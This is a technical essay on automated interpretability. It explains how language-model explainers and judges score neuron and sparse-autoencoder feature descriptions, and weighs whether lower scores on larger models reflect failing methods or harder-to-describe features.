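# When a language model grades interpretability lower on bigger models: telling a failing method from a harder target

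## How a language model grades interpretability

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe the internal parts of another and to grade those descriptions. It is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying its parts. Researchers first did this work by hand, looking at one part at a time and guessing what it responded to. This is impractical for a whole language model, since even GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, has 307,200 neurons.

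In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of each neuron, then use the description to predict the neuron's activity on other text. They graded each neuron by how closely the predictions matched its actual activity. Most of the grades were low, and they were lower still for larger models. OpenAI, where the team worked, suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. A low grade on a bigger model could mean that the describing and grading work less well there, or that there is more to describe. Because of how researchers produce the grade, we can't tell which from the grade alone.

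### Neurons, latents and polysemanticity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it turns each token into long lists of numbers. A neuron is one entry in such a list, and its value on a token is its activation. If a neuron in the subject model (the model under study) stays near zero on most text and rises on German words, the obvious interpretation is that it detects German.

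Many neurons have no such reading. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This is called polysemanticity, and it is common. The Alignment Forum essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work from 2020 in which the neurons of a small language model seemed to fire on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

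Why would a network mix things up in this way? The leading hypothesis is superposition, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, set out as follows. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A model that has use for more concepts than that can give them directions that overlap a little. The overlap does small harm as long as each concept is rare, because two overlapping concepts then seldom turn up on the same token. The price is that a single neuron carries a share of many concepts. (Polysemanticity is the observation and superposition a proposed cause of it; other causes are possible.)

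If superposition is right, the meaningful units are directions, and one needs a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues, the SAE takes an activation vector x and computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b),  x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is one direction in the dictionary, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector c holds the amount of each direction in the mix, and x̂ is the resulting copy of x. Training minimises

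‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where the first term grows when the copy is poor and the second grows with the total amount of dictionary items in use. The constant α sets the balance. Each entry of c is a latent, with its own activation on every token, just like a neuron.

Dictionaries can be very large. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used one with about 131,000 latents per layer for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Between 30 and 66 of these are active on the average token, depending on the layer. They found that latents earn clearly higher interpretability scores than neurons. However, an SAE's copy of the activations loses information. When Cunningham and colleagues substituted the copy for the real activations at one layer of a small model, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40. Arora,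 Wu and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. "Feature" therefore covers both latents and neurons here, and means a unit of internal activity that someone proposes as meaningful.

### From activating texts to a description

Most researchers now use or adapt the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, who first ran the subject model over 10 million tokens of web text, in chunks of 256, and recorded the activation of every latent on every token. Some latents drop out at this point because they fired too rarely to provide enough evidence. On average, 15% of those in the 131,000-latent dictionaries never fired on this sample, and 30% fired no more than 200 times.

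For each remaining latent, the pipeline picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the latent is active. It puts delimiters around the active tokens and lists their activation strengths after each snippet. A language model called the explainer (here Llama 3.1 70B) reads the snippets and writes a short description of what they have in common. One latent fired on phrases such as "circle back", "will return" and "forced to retreat", and the explainer described the pattern as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal.

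The choice of snippets has a large effect on the description. For one latent, the explainer saw only the strongest examples and wrote about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Given examples from the whole range of activation, it added zones, cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the description's accuracy on whole texts rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For a latent for food and leftovers, the strongest examples led to a good description (0.89), but the wider sample led to a vague remark about prepositions and articles (0.54).

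A second language model, the judge, then receives the description and texts that the explainer did not see. New texts matter because a description can fit the texts it was based on by chance. Without seeing the activations, the judge predicts from the description alone where the feature should be active, and a formula compares its predictions with the recorded activations. Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 texts in which the latent was inactive. Many studies use fewer texts. *C2R* (2026), a paper on a new way of training SAEs, sampled 128 latents per SAE, showed the explainer 15 texts for each latent and had GPT-5-mini judge 15 more.

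### Simulation

The original score, from 2023, asks the judge for the most. It predicts the feature's activation on every single token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, and in this role researchers also call it a simulator. Write aᵢ for the real activation on token i, pᵢ for the prediction, and ā and p̄ for their averages over all tokens in the test. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation

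r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

The score r runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0 on average. Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that r stays the same if one multiplies all predictions by a positive number or adds a constant to them, so the judge only has to predict the pattern of highs and lows, in any units. Among the first latents that Cunningham and colleagues list, the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scores 0.55, one about legal terms and court cases scores 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scores −0.11, slightly worse than no description at all.

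Simulation gives higher scores to descriptions that identify the exact token and its relative strength, but it is expensive. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that released an early version of the Paulo pipeline, put the cost at $4,700 per million features with a cheap judge, compared with $125 for the simpler scores described below. Researchers therefore test few tokens per feature, and since most features are rare, a small random sample may contain no strong activation. They usually address this with "top-and-random" sampling, where half the test texts activate the feature strongly and the other half are chosen at random. Cunningham and colleagues used five of each, 640 tokens in all.

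This sampling is biased, as an example from EleutherAI shows. A latent fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't", so the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. Yet the strongly activating texts all contain "stop" in the right context, and the random texts rarely contain the word at all, so the broad description still correlates well with when the latent fires.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) measured the effect in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took features with known labels and doubled the number of inputs carrying the label by adding wrong ones at random, which should lower any sound score. The correlation fell in 99.9% of cases when computed over an unbiased sample, but in only 60% over a top-and-random sample.

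A high simulation score doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate. OpenAI interprets a score of 0.8 as meaning that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached that score. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-2 XL neurons fire on all and only the texts that their descriptions pick out, and found that even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates.

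### Detection

Paulo and colleagues instead treat the description as a classifier, because a latent is inactive on nearly all text and most of what there is to know about it is whether it will fire. In detection, the judge reads a description and a few whole texts, then decides whether each text activates the latent.

Let h be the share of activating texts to which the judge answers yes, and c the share of silent texts to which it answers no. The usual score is the balanced accuracy,

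BA = (h + c) / 2

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for a coin. The balancing matters because test sets are often lopsided. EleutherAI's had 50 activating texts and 20 silent ones, so a judge that answered yes to everything would be right 71% of the time; its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5.

Some studies, including *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), report the AUC (area under the curve) instead. The AUC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen activating text higher than a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counting half. Its chance level is again 0.5. The AUC uses graded answers, but for a judge that only answers yes or no, it equals the balanced accuracy.

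When Paulo and colleagues gave their judge descriptions at random, the median detection score was 0.51, close to the chance level. The real descriptions had a median of 0.74.

Detection requires the judge to recognize the kind of text that activates a feature, but not to find the token. The score can stay high even when a description is too broad. Suppose a latent fires in 10 texts out of 10,000, and its description fits those 10 and 10 others. Half the texts that fit the description are wrong, but h is 1 and c is 9,980/9,990, so the balanced accuracy is 0.9995. A test with 100 random silent texts has about a nine in ten chance of including none of the 10 wrong ones, in which case the score is a perfect 1. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness when they doubled the labels, as balanced accuracy fell in only 54% of cases and AUC in 59%. Choosing silent texts that resemble the activating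 ones fixes this, but takes more work.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing goes back to testing individual tokens, and takes about as much compute as detection. The judge reads texts in which delimiters mark certain tokens, and says for each text whether the marked tokens fit the description. In some texts the marks are on tokens where the feature is active, and in the rest they are on other tokens. The score is again balanced accuracy or AUC, with chance at 0.5.

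Implementations differ in where they place the wrong marks. EleutherAI placed them on inactive tokens inside activating texts. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their scores, places them in texts where the feature doesn't activate, as Chen describes. These are different tests with the same name, and a description that passes one may do worse on the other.

Fuzzing rewards a description that names the right tokens, but it can miss whether the description gets the context right. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the explainer described one latent of Gemma 2 9B as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" and added that the tone was often formal or descriptive. The latent fires on the "is" in "this is technically correct syntax", for example. The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. The judge could confirm that a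 marked "is" was a linking verb, but it had little to go on when shown a whole text without marks, because nearly every English text contains linking verbs and the latent fires on only some of them.

Fuzzing and simulation scores usually agree, but they can diverge too. A latent with the description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The description makes it easy to tell a marked link from marked ordinary prose, but it doesn't help with the harder task of predicting which part of the link activates the latent. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and only 0.44 for detection. One score can therefore fall without the others falling.

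### Ratings on a rubric

The simplest method is to ask the language model for a score directly. *ScopeSAE* (2026) gives GPT-4o a written rubric and the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and GPT-4o returns a description, a label for the type of trigger and a score. The SAE's interpretability score is the average of these scores over 100 randomly chosen features.

A rubric can reward qualities that the other scores ignore, such as whether the examples form one coherent idea. But the judge makes no prediction that could be proved wrong, and it sees only texts on which the feature fires. Oikarinen and colleagues show that asking whether a description fits the top examples amounts to measuring recall, the share of activating inputs that the description covers. In their example, a hypothetical neuron that fires on pictures of pets is tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a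 flamingo. The descriptions "pet" and "animal" both have a recall of 1, although the neuron doesn't fire on half the pictures that "animal" covers.

A rubric also has no natural chance level. To interpret a 3 out of 5, one would have to see how the same judge scores mismatched descriptions taken from other features.

Hybrids exist. Purity, one of the four measures in a framework called FADE, has the judge rate ordinary texts by how clearly they express the described concept: 0 for absent, 1 for partial, 2 for clear. The partial cases drop out. One then ranks the remaining texts by the feature's activation and computes the average precision, which is high when the texts at the top of the ranking are the ones that express the concept. Here the rubric supplies the labels and the feature's own behaviour decides the score. (Other tests drop the written description altogether, such as the intruder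 test, in which the judge looks for the one text in a set that does not activate the feature.)

All of these scores are based on a feature's inputs, but some features are easier to understand from their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to produce words about reputation. It has no simple description in terms of the text before it, and its detection score is 0.6. A low score of this kind is weak evidence about whether people could understand the latent, because the description covered its inputs instead of its effect on the output.

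### A worked example

Suppose a latent fires on words for a formal criminal accusation. Most of its activating texts contain some form of "charge", and the explainer, given only those texts, describes the latent as "forms of the word 'charge'". The judge gets this description and ten new texts.

| | Test text | Latent active? | Judge's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prosecutors charged two brothers with arson. | yes | yes | yes |
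| 2 | She pleaded not guilty to every charge. | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | The charges carry up to ten years in prison. | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | A third man faces the same charge in Ohio. | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | A grand jury indicted him on Monday. | yes | no | no |
| 6 | Leave the phone to charge overnight. | no | yes | no |
| 7 | The recipe needs two eggs and some salt. | no | no | yes |
| 8 | Snow closed the mountain road for a week. | no | no | yes |
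| 9 | The museum opens at ten on Sundays. | no | no | yes |
| 10 | He plays second violin in the town orchestra. | no | no | yes |

The judge accepts four of the five activating texts, so h = 0.8. It rejects four of the five silent ones, so c = 0.8 as well, and the detection score is 0.8. The description causes one error by being too narrow to cover "indicted" and the other by being too broad to exclude the phone.

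Replacing the phone sentence with another one about the weather raises c to 1 and the score to 0.9. Keeping the phone sentence but replacing the recipe and snow sentences with ones about a hotel that charges a late fee and a cavalry charge at dawn lowers c to 0.4 and the score to 0.6. The latent, the description and the judge stay the same throughout.

If a better explainer describes the original ten texts with "words for a formal criminal accusation, such as 'charged' or 'indicted'", a competent judge gets everything right and the score is 1. With the first description and a judge that overlooks "charges" in text 3, h is 0.6 and the score is 0.7.

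Fuzzing gives yet another score. It marks the active word in texts 1 to 5 and a random word in each of the others, such as "overnight" in the sentence about the phone. The judge correctly rejects "overnight", and its only mistake is on "indicted". The fuzzing score is 0.9 because the marks hide the fact that the description ignores context.

### What a lower number leaves open

An interpretability score depends on the feature, the explainer that described it, the judge that applied the description, and the texts the judge had to classify. The texts can have a surprisingly large effect. Chen examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 small and found that a rule that ignores the description and only counts the marked tokens, given how many marks the wrong examples carry, reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that judged the same items reached 0.838.

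Moving to a bigger subject model changes several of these ingredients at once. The features are new because they come from a different network and usually from a newly trained SAE. The activating texts are also new because the pipeline selects them by where the new features fire. Most researchers keep the explainer and the judge fixed, but both can still affect the comparison. For example, a judge may be good enough for a small model's features but not for a large model's.

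In 2024, EleutherAI's descriptions of latents from Llama 3 8B scored worse than its descriptions of latents from GPT-2, a far smaller model. The group offered two possible reasons and left both for later work. One was that the Llama dictionaries were smaller in proportion to the model, which would be a fault of the method. The other was that the Llama latents required more complex descriptions.

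## Whether scores fall as the explained model grows

### The 2023 result

The best-known evidence that bigger models score lower comes from OpenAI's 2023 study, in which Bills and colleagues varied the size of the subject model, the explainer and the simulator in turn. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that a larger subject made scores "plummet", while a larger explainer raised them slowly. It also reports that a larger simulator predicted activations better, but still not as well as people did.

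Gains from using a better explainer seem to have flattened since then. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little higher than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and that both did about as well as a human's, although the team hadn't tuned its prompts for Claude. The choice of judge still matters, especially for simulation. When the two models judged the same descriptions, Claude produced higher simulation scores than Llama, but their fuzzing and detection scores had similar distributions. The 2023 fall was in simulation scores, so it may partly reflect GPT-4's limits as a simulator.

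OpenAI's suggestion that later layers are harder to explain has some support in the same data. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fall with depth within GPT-2 XL. But this explains the fall with model size only if a neuron's score depends on the number of layers below it. Suppose the average score is 0.30 in the first layer and drops by 0.005 with each further layer. A 12-layer model then averages about 0.27 and a 48-layer model, like GPT-2 XL, about 0.18, even though layer 10 is equally easy to explain in both. If the score depends instead on the fraction of the network's layers below the neuron, both models have the same average, and the fall with model size must have another cause.

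SAE latents show a different pattern with depth. Paulo and colleagues found that scores were lowest in the first few layers and flat after that.

The choice of unit also has a very large effect. Neurons in layer 10 had an average top-and-random score of 0.147. Bills and colleagues searched for better directions in that layer. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions more closely, and repeated. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. The search optimised the same score that it reported, which inflates the result, but the subject model was the same throughout. Arora and colleagues' 2026 finding that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents is a reason for caution about attributing the 2023 trend only to neurons being a bad unit.

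### Scores for sparse dictionaries

The most useful later numbers come from *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), which scored four subject models with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and judge. The paper compared SAEs with skip transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but instead of reconstructing a set of activations, it learns to predict a component's output from its input. Here the component was the MLP, the part of each layer that contains the neurons. The skip version adds a direct linear path from input to output, so the latents only have to account for what that path misses.

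All the dictionaries below use 32 latents per token. Fuzzing and detection scores are percentages.

| Subject model | Dictionary size | SAE fuzzing | SAE detection | SAE simulation | Skip transcoder fuzzing | Skip transcoder detection | Skip transcoder simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 0.28 | 86.4 | 80.9 | 0.47 |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 78.4 | 72.7 | 0.35 | 89.5 | 83.8 | 0.51 |
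| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 77.2 | 71.7 | 0.34 | 85.7 | 79.4 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 80.5 | 75.8 | 0.35 | 84.6 | 79.6 | 0.44 |

Every score rises from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one, which has the same architecture. From Pythia 410M to Gemma 2 2B, the SAE's fuzzing score rises by 2.1 points and the skip transcoder's falls by 4.9. Both changes are between the same two models, with the same explainer and judge. If Gemma's MLPs simply did things that are harder to put into words, we would expect both scores to drop.

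Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. The fuzzing and detection averages cover 500 latents. If scores for individual latents have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is my guess but a reasonable order of magnitude, the difference between two averages has a standard error of just under 1 point.

The skip transcoder's fall is then much larger than the noise, and the SAE's rise is about two standard errors. The simulation averages cover only 50 latents, so a gap of 0.01 between two models is not meaningful.

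The rise within Pythia should also be interpreted cautiously, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that scores of this kind fail to separate trained networks from random ones. Outside Pythia, EleutherAI's latents from Llama 3 8B scored below its latents from GPT-2, and *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which used human judges, found no effect of size in vision models.

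### What the large SAE releases report

Several groups have published SAEs for whole families of language models, including models far larger than GPT-2 XL. These families are a natural place to look for a trend, but few of the accompanying papers give interpretability scores by the size of the explained model. A dash in the table means the work gives no such score.

| Work | Subject models | Unit | Metric | Judge | Direction with size |
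|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Several sizes, including GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Neurons | Simulation | GPT-4 | Falls steeply |
| Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose | Pythia 160M and 410M, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B | SAE latents | Fuzzing, detection, simulation | Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly rises |
| Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose | The same four | Skip-transcoder latents | Fuzzing, detection, simulation | Llama 3.1 70B | Rises within Pythia, lower in Llama and Gemma |
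| Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench* | Pythia 160M, Gemma 2 2B and 9B | SAE latents | Detection | GPT-4o-mini | No trend stated |
| *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) | Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B | SAE latents (Gemma Scope 2) | – | – | Same pattern of label generalisation at each size |
| *Qwen-Scope* (2026) | Seven Qwen models, 1.7B to 35B | SAE latents | – | – | – |
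| He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | SAE latents | – | – | – |

SAEBench is a suite of eight tests for SAEs. Its interpretability test gives the judge 14 texts per latent, ten chosen at random and four chosen because they activate the latent. The score is plain accuracy on this unbalanced set, so it isn't comparable with balanced accuracies from other studies. When Karvonen and colleagues compare Pythia 160M with Gemma 2 2B, they focus on the other tests. Trends in reconstruction were similar in both models, but tests for specific concepts, such as professions, behaved differently. Their explanation is that the smaller model represents those concepts less well. The same test can therefore measure different things in models of different sizes.

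The study of Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, tests whether a latent's label still holds when the text changes language, script or wording. The study's main pattern appears in the 1B, 12B and 27B models. This could happen whether interpretability scores rise, fall or stay level as the model grows.

*Qwen-Scope*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, evaluates its SAEs by their uses, such as steering a model's output and detecting toxic text. He et al. measure how well their SAEs reconstruct activations, and leave automated labelling to future work. In Qwen3 1.7B, their SAEs captured a substantial share of the variation in activations almost everywhere, but in the 4B model they captured notably less at the MLP outputs of the intermediate layers. An SAE can therefore do worse on a bigger model even before anyone describes its features.

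### What else changes with size

Comparisons between subject models rarely isolate model size, and dictionary size is the clearest confound. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability scores generally rose as they enlarged the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and *CE-Bench* (2025) reports the same trend for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. In the four-model comparison above, Gemma's dictionary is four times the size of Pythia 160M's, which could explain some or all of the rise in the SAE's score.

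No way of holding dictionary size constant is neutral. The Gemma 3 study uses 16,384 latents at every model size, so the dictionary shrinks relative to layer width as the subject gets wider. *Qwen-Scope* uses 16 latents per dimension for its dense models, which keeps the proportion fixed but gives bigger models more latents. Neither choice guarantees that the dictionary grows in proportion to the number of features in the subject. The dictionaries for the two Pythia models differ in both total latents and latents per dimension, with 43 per dimension for the 160M model and 64 for the 410M model.

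Sparsity, the number of latents active on each token, affects scores about as much as the step between the Pythia models. When Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose used 64 latents per token instead of 32 in the Pythia 160M SAE, the fuzzing score fell by 2.8 points and the detection score by 3.0. Moving from Pythia 160M to 410M raised the fuzzing score by 3.8 points and the detection score by 2.5.

Bigger models usually have more layers, and researchers have to decide which ones to compare. Karvonen and colleagues took layer 8 of Pythia 160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B as middle layers, but the first is about two thirds of the way through its network and the second just under half. For the largest models, cost often limits the choice. *Gemma Scope* (2024) covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B but only selected layers of the 27B model, and He and colleagues have so far trained SAEs for only the first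 nine layers of Qwen3 8B. If SAE latents score lowest in the first few layers, as Paulo and colleagues found, comparing the average of those nine layers with the average of all 28 in Qwen3 1.7B could produce a fall unrelated to model size. Scores also depend slightly on the position within a layer, as SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, scored slightly better than those trained on MLP outputs.

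Training data also differ. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* were trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens each, while those of Karvonen and colleagues were trained on 500 million. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose used one training corpus for Pythia and another for Llama and Gemma, and changed the scoring corpus too. Paulo and colleagues found that the corpus had little effect on scores, but it changes which latents get a score. In the 131,000-latent dictionaries, the share of latents that fired too rarely to be scored fell from 30% on web text to 15% on text closer to the SAE's training data. For a dictionary of 16,000 latents, the share on web text was about 10%. A bigger dictionary may therefore lose more of its rare latents before scoring begins.

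The subject models differ in more than size. OpenAI found that training a model with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its activation, could raise its scores, and model families don't all use the same one. In *Qwen-Scope*, only the 27B model has been further trained to follow instructions. Size is also ambiguous. One of the Qwen models has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion on any token, and its layers are no wider than those of the 1.7B model.

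### The valley of confused abstractions

Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes a graph by Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, who expected interpretability to fall, rise and fall again as models grow stronger. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on confused substitutes, a stage called the "valley of confused abstractions". Still stronger models can represent the concepts properly and become clearer, until around human level, where they begin to use concepts that are precise but alien to people.

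The idea came from work on vision models, and Olah gives examples in a comment on the essay *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. A recogniser of handwritten digits with no hidden layer is easy to understand, but one with a single hidden layer is very hard to understand. AlexNet, a much larger image classifier, is clearer, and its successor InceptionV1 is clearer still. Olah calls these observations unsystematic and describes the graph as a vague intuition people shouldn't take too seriously.

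Researchers dispute whether language models have such a valley. That essay placed GPT-2 near the bottom, which would predict rising scores for stronger models. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, objected that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The essay's author replied that one-layer transformers could come before the valley, where models are still easy to interpret. That is possible, but the hypothesis rules out little until someone specifies where the valley begins.

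Some evidence suggests that concepts become more distinct as models grow. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained an SAE on Pythia 12B, kept the latents with reliable labels, and checked which of them became active when they fed in aligned activations from smaller Pythia models. Fewer than 5% became active in models below 200 million parameters, and about 95% did at 410 million. However, the test measures every model against the concepts of Pythia 12B, so a small model with clear concepts of its own would still do badly.

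Olah also lists other possible causes of the valley, including overfitting and superposition, and thinks that superposition is the main one in language models. Confused concepts should lower the scores of any unit, because even a perfect dictionary would contain them, whereas superposition should mainly lower the scores of neurons, because SAEs are designed to undo it. Falling scores for neurons and rising scores for SAE latents fit superposition better, although the two results come from different subjects, judges and years.

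A commenter on the same essay suggests that the graph might describe the amount one can understand instead of the fraction. If 80% of a small model's 1,000 features have good descriptions and 20% of a large model's 100,000 do, the number of understood features grows 25-fold, from 800 to 20,000, even though the average score falls.

Hubinger suspects that the final decline, into alien concepts, would shrink or disappear if a stronger overseer replaced the human. For automated scores, this predicts that a fixed judge would give lower scores to the most capable subjects and that a better judge would recover some of the loss. Testing the whole curve would require at least four model sizes scored in the same way. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose have four, but their subjects come from three model families and the largest has only about 2 billion parameters.

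## The possible causes of a low score

Paulo and colleagues treat an interpretability score as a measure of both a feature and the tools used to interpret it. They expect a feature with no simple interpretation to score badly, and they also propose using the score as feedback to train explainers and tune the rest of the pipeline. A score of 0.55 can measure either one only if we know how much of the 0.45 shortfall is due to the feature and how much to the tools.

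### Four gaps

The following accounting comes from none of the works cited here, and it uses invented numbers. Take one feature, one scoring method and one description budget, meaning the maximum length allowed for a description. Imagine an ideal judge that applies a description exactly as written and uses no other information. Four scores then matter:

- C, the ceiling, is the best score that a description of any length could get from the ideal judge.
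- B is the best score that a description within the budget could get from the ideal judge.
- A is the ideal judge's score for the description that the explainer actually wrote.
- S is the observed score, which comes from the real judge and the same description.

The shortfall from a perfect score is then

1 − S = (1 − C) + (C − B) + (B − A) + (A − S)

In order, these are the ceiling gap, the length gap, the explainer gap and the judge gap. Suppose the ceiling is 0.95, the best 20-word description would score 0.85, the actual description would score 0.70 with an ideal judge, and the observed score is 0.55. The ceiling gap is then 0.05, the length gap is 0.10, and the explainer and judge gaps are 0.15 each.

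Two thirds of this shortfall is method failure, because a good 20-word description exists and the pipeline did not find it or did not apply it properly. The other third is due to target complexity, which is how much description a feature needs for its behaviour to be predicted to a given accuracy. If the score is a balanced accuracy, 0.55 is barely above chance, so a feature that 20 words could describe well would look almost meaningless.

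All four scores are averages over many tests, and the result of a single test can be far from the average. Van der Ben and colleagues drew five samples of text for one latent of Pythia 160M and got five nearly identical descriptions, all about algebraic equations and variable assignments. But the simulation scores of these descriptions covered nearly the full range of the metric.

### Evidence on the size of the gaps

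The ceiling needs a restriction on which explanations count, because a long enough list of activating texts would predict the feature perfectly without explaining anything. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) shows how one might find a practical ceiling. It describes the neurons of an image classifier with logical formulas over a fixed list of concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". It measures fit as the area where the neuron fires and the formula holds, divided by the area where at least one of these is true.

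The mean fit rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, then levelled off. One neuron had a fit of 0.05 when labelled "bullring" and 0.17 with a ten-concept formula, which showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. In a second model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, the fit was still rising past 30 concepts. The level at which the curve flattens also depends on the list of concepts used. Mu and Andreas suggest that part of the unexplained behaviour could come from concepts missing from their list, and part from noisy activations.

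For language models, Zhang and Wang (2026) varied the description length directly in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. Their judge reads a description and ranks three texts by how strongly they activate the latent, and the score is the share of rankings that are entirely correct (one in six by chance). When they asked the explainer for 15, 30 and 60 words, the score rose from 57.3% to 58.9% to 60.2%. This suggests that length has a small effect, but the average description only grew from 23 to 35 words, so the explainer left much of the extra length unused. *PRISM* uses extra length to give a feature several descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) shows a GPT-2 XL neuron with separate descriptions for quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles, which is more than a single short phrase could cover.

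Measuring the explainer gap exactly requires knowing the best possible description. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) found the best description among short logical formulas. The usual search missed the best formula, or connected its concepts differently, for 9% of neurons in one vision network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. The loss was small, however. Among the affected neurons in the first network, the average fit was 0.073 instead of 0.077.

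Explainers that write free text can make much larger errors. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of a latent that had been labelled "third-person singular verbs" but fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the explainer with a score called clarity. A language model writes new texts that fit the description, and clarity is high if these texts activate the feature more strongly than ordinary text does. Replacing Llama 3.2 1B with GPT-4o as the explainer raised the average clarity of SAE latents from 0.39 to 0.61.

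The judge gap can be negative, because a real judge may score higher than one that applies the description literally. In the earlier example of a latent for criminal accusations, the description "forms of the word 'charge'" scored 0.8. A judge that guessed the intended meaning and accepted "indicted" would score 0.9, so the judge gap would be −0.1.

Shortcuts can have the same effect, as Chen's rule for counting marked tokens shows. A judge may also be able to guess the answer from the text alone. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines a related test, in which a language model uses an explanation to predict another model's answers on a task. The predicting model seemed to rely mostly on solving the task directly, and the explanations added little. If shortcuts raised the observed score in the invented example from 0.55 to 0.80, the total shortfall would be only 0.20, even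 though the ceiling, length and explainer gaps still add up to 0.30.

The closest thing to a breakdown of real failures comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to describe the latents of Llama 3.1 8B, and had a judge compare each description with the latent's existing label on Neuronpedia. They then went through 100 descriptions with a score of zero by hand:

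| Main cause of the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| The existing label was wrong or vague | 43.5% |
| The new description was wrong | 27% |
| The latent fired too rarely to characterise | 18% |
| The judge misjudged the match | 11% |

In one case, the latent fired on phrases like "rather than", and the new description correctly mentioned comparisons and contrasts. The description scored zero because the existing label was about technical and computational terms. Most of the zeros were therefore not caused by the new explainer. However, none of the categories covers features that are too complex for a short description, so Li and colleagues must have put any such cases in another category.

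### When the feature finder is at fault

In describing the four gaps, we took the feature as given. But an SAE or other feature finder may return units that the subject model doesn't use, and then the explainer and judge are working on the wrong units. This wouldn't necessarily lower the score, since latents from networks with random weights can score about as well as latents from trained ones.

Feature finders are also inconsistent. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), changing only the random seed of an SAE changes some of its latents, and latents that appear under more seeds have higher detection scores on average. If latents that appear under fewer seeds are mostly artefacts of training, and SAEs for bigger models contain more of them, average scores could fall even if the model's own concepts are no more complex. This is speculative,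 and many latents that appeared under only one seed also had high scores.

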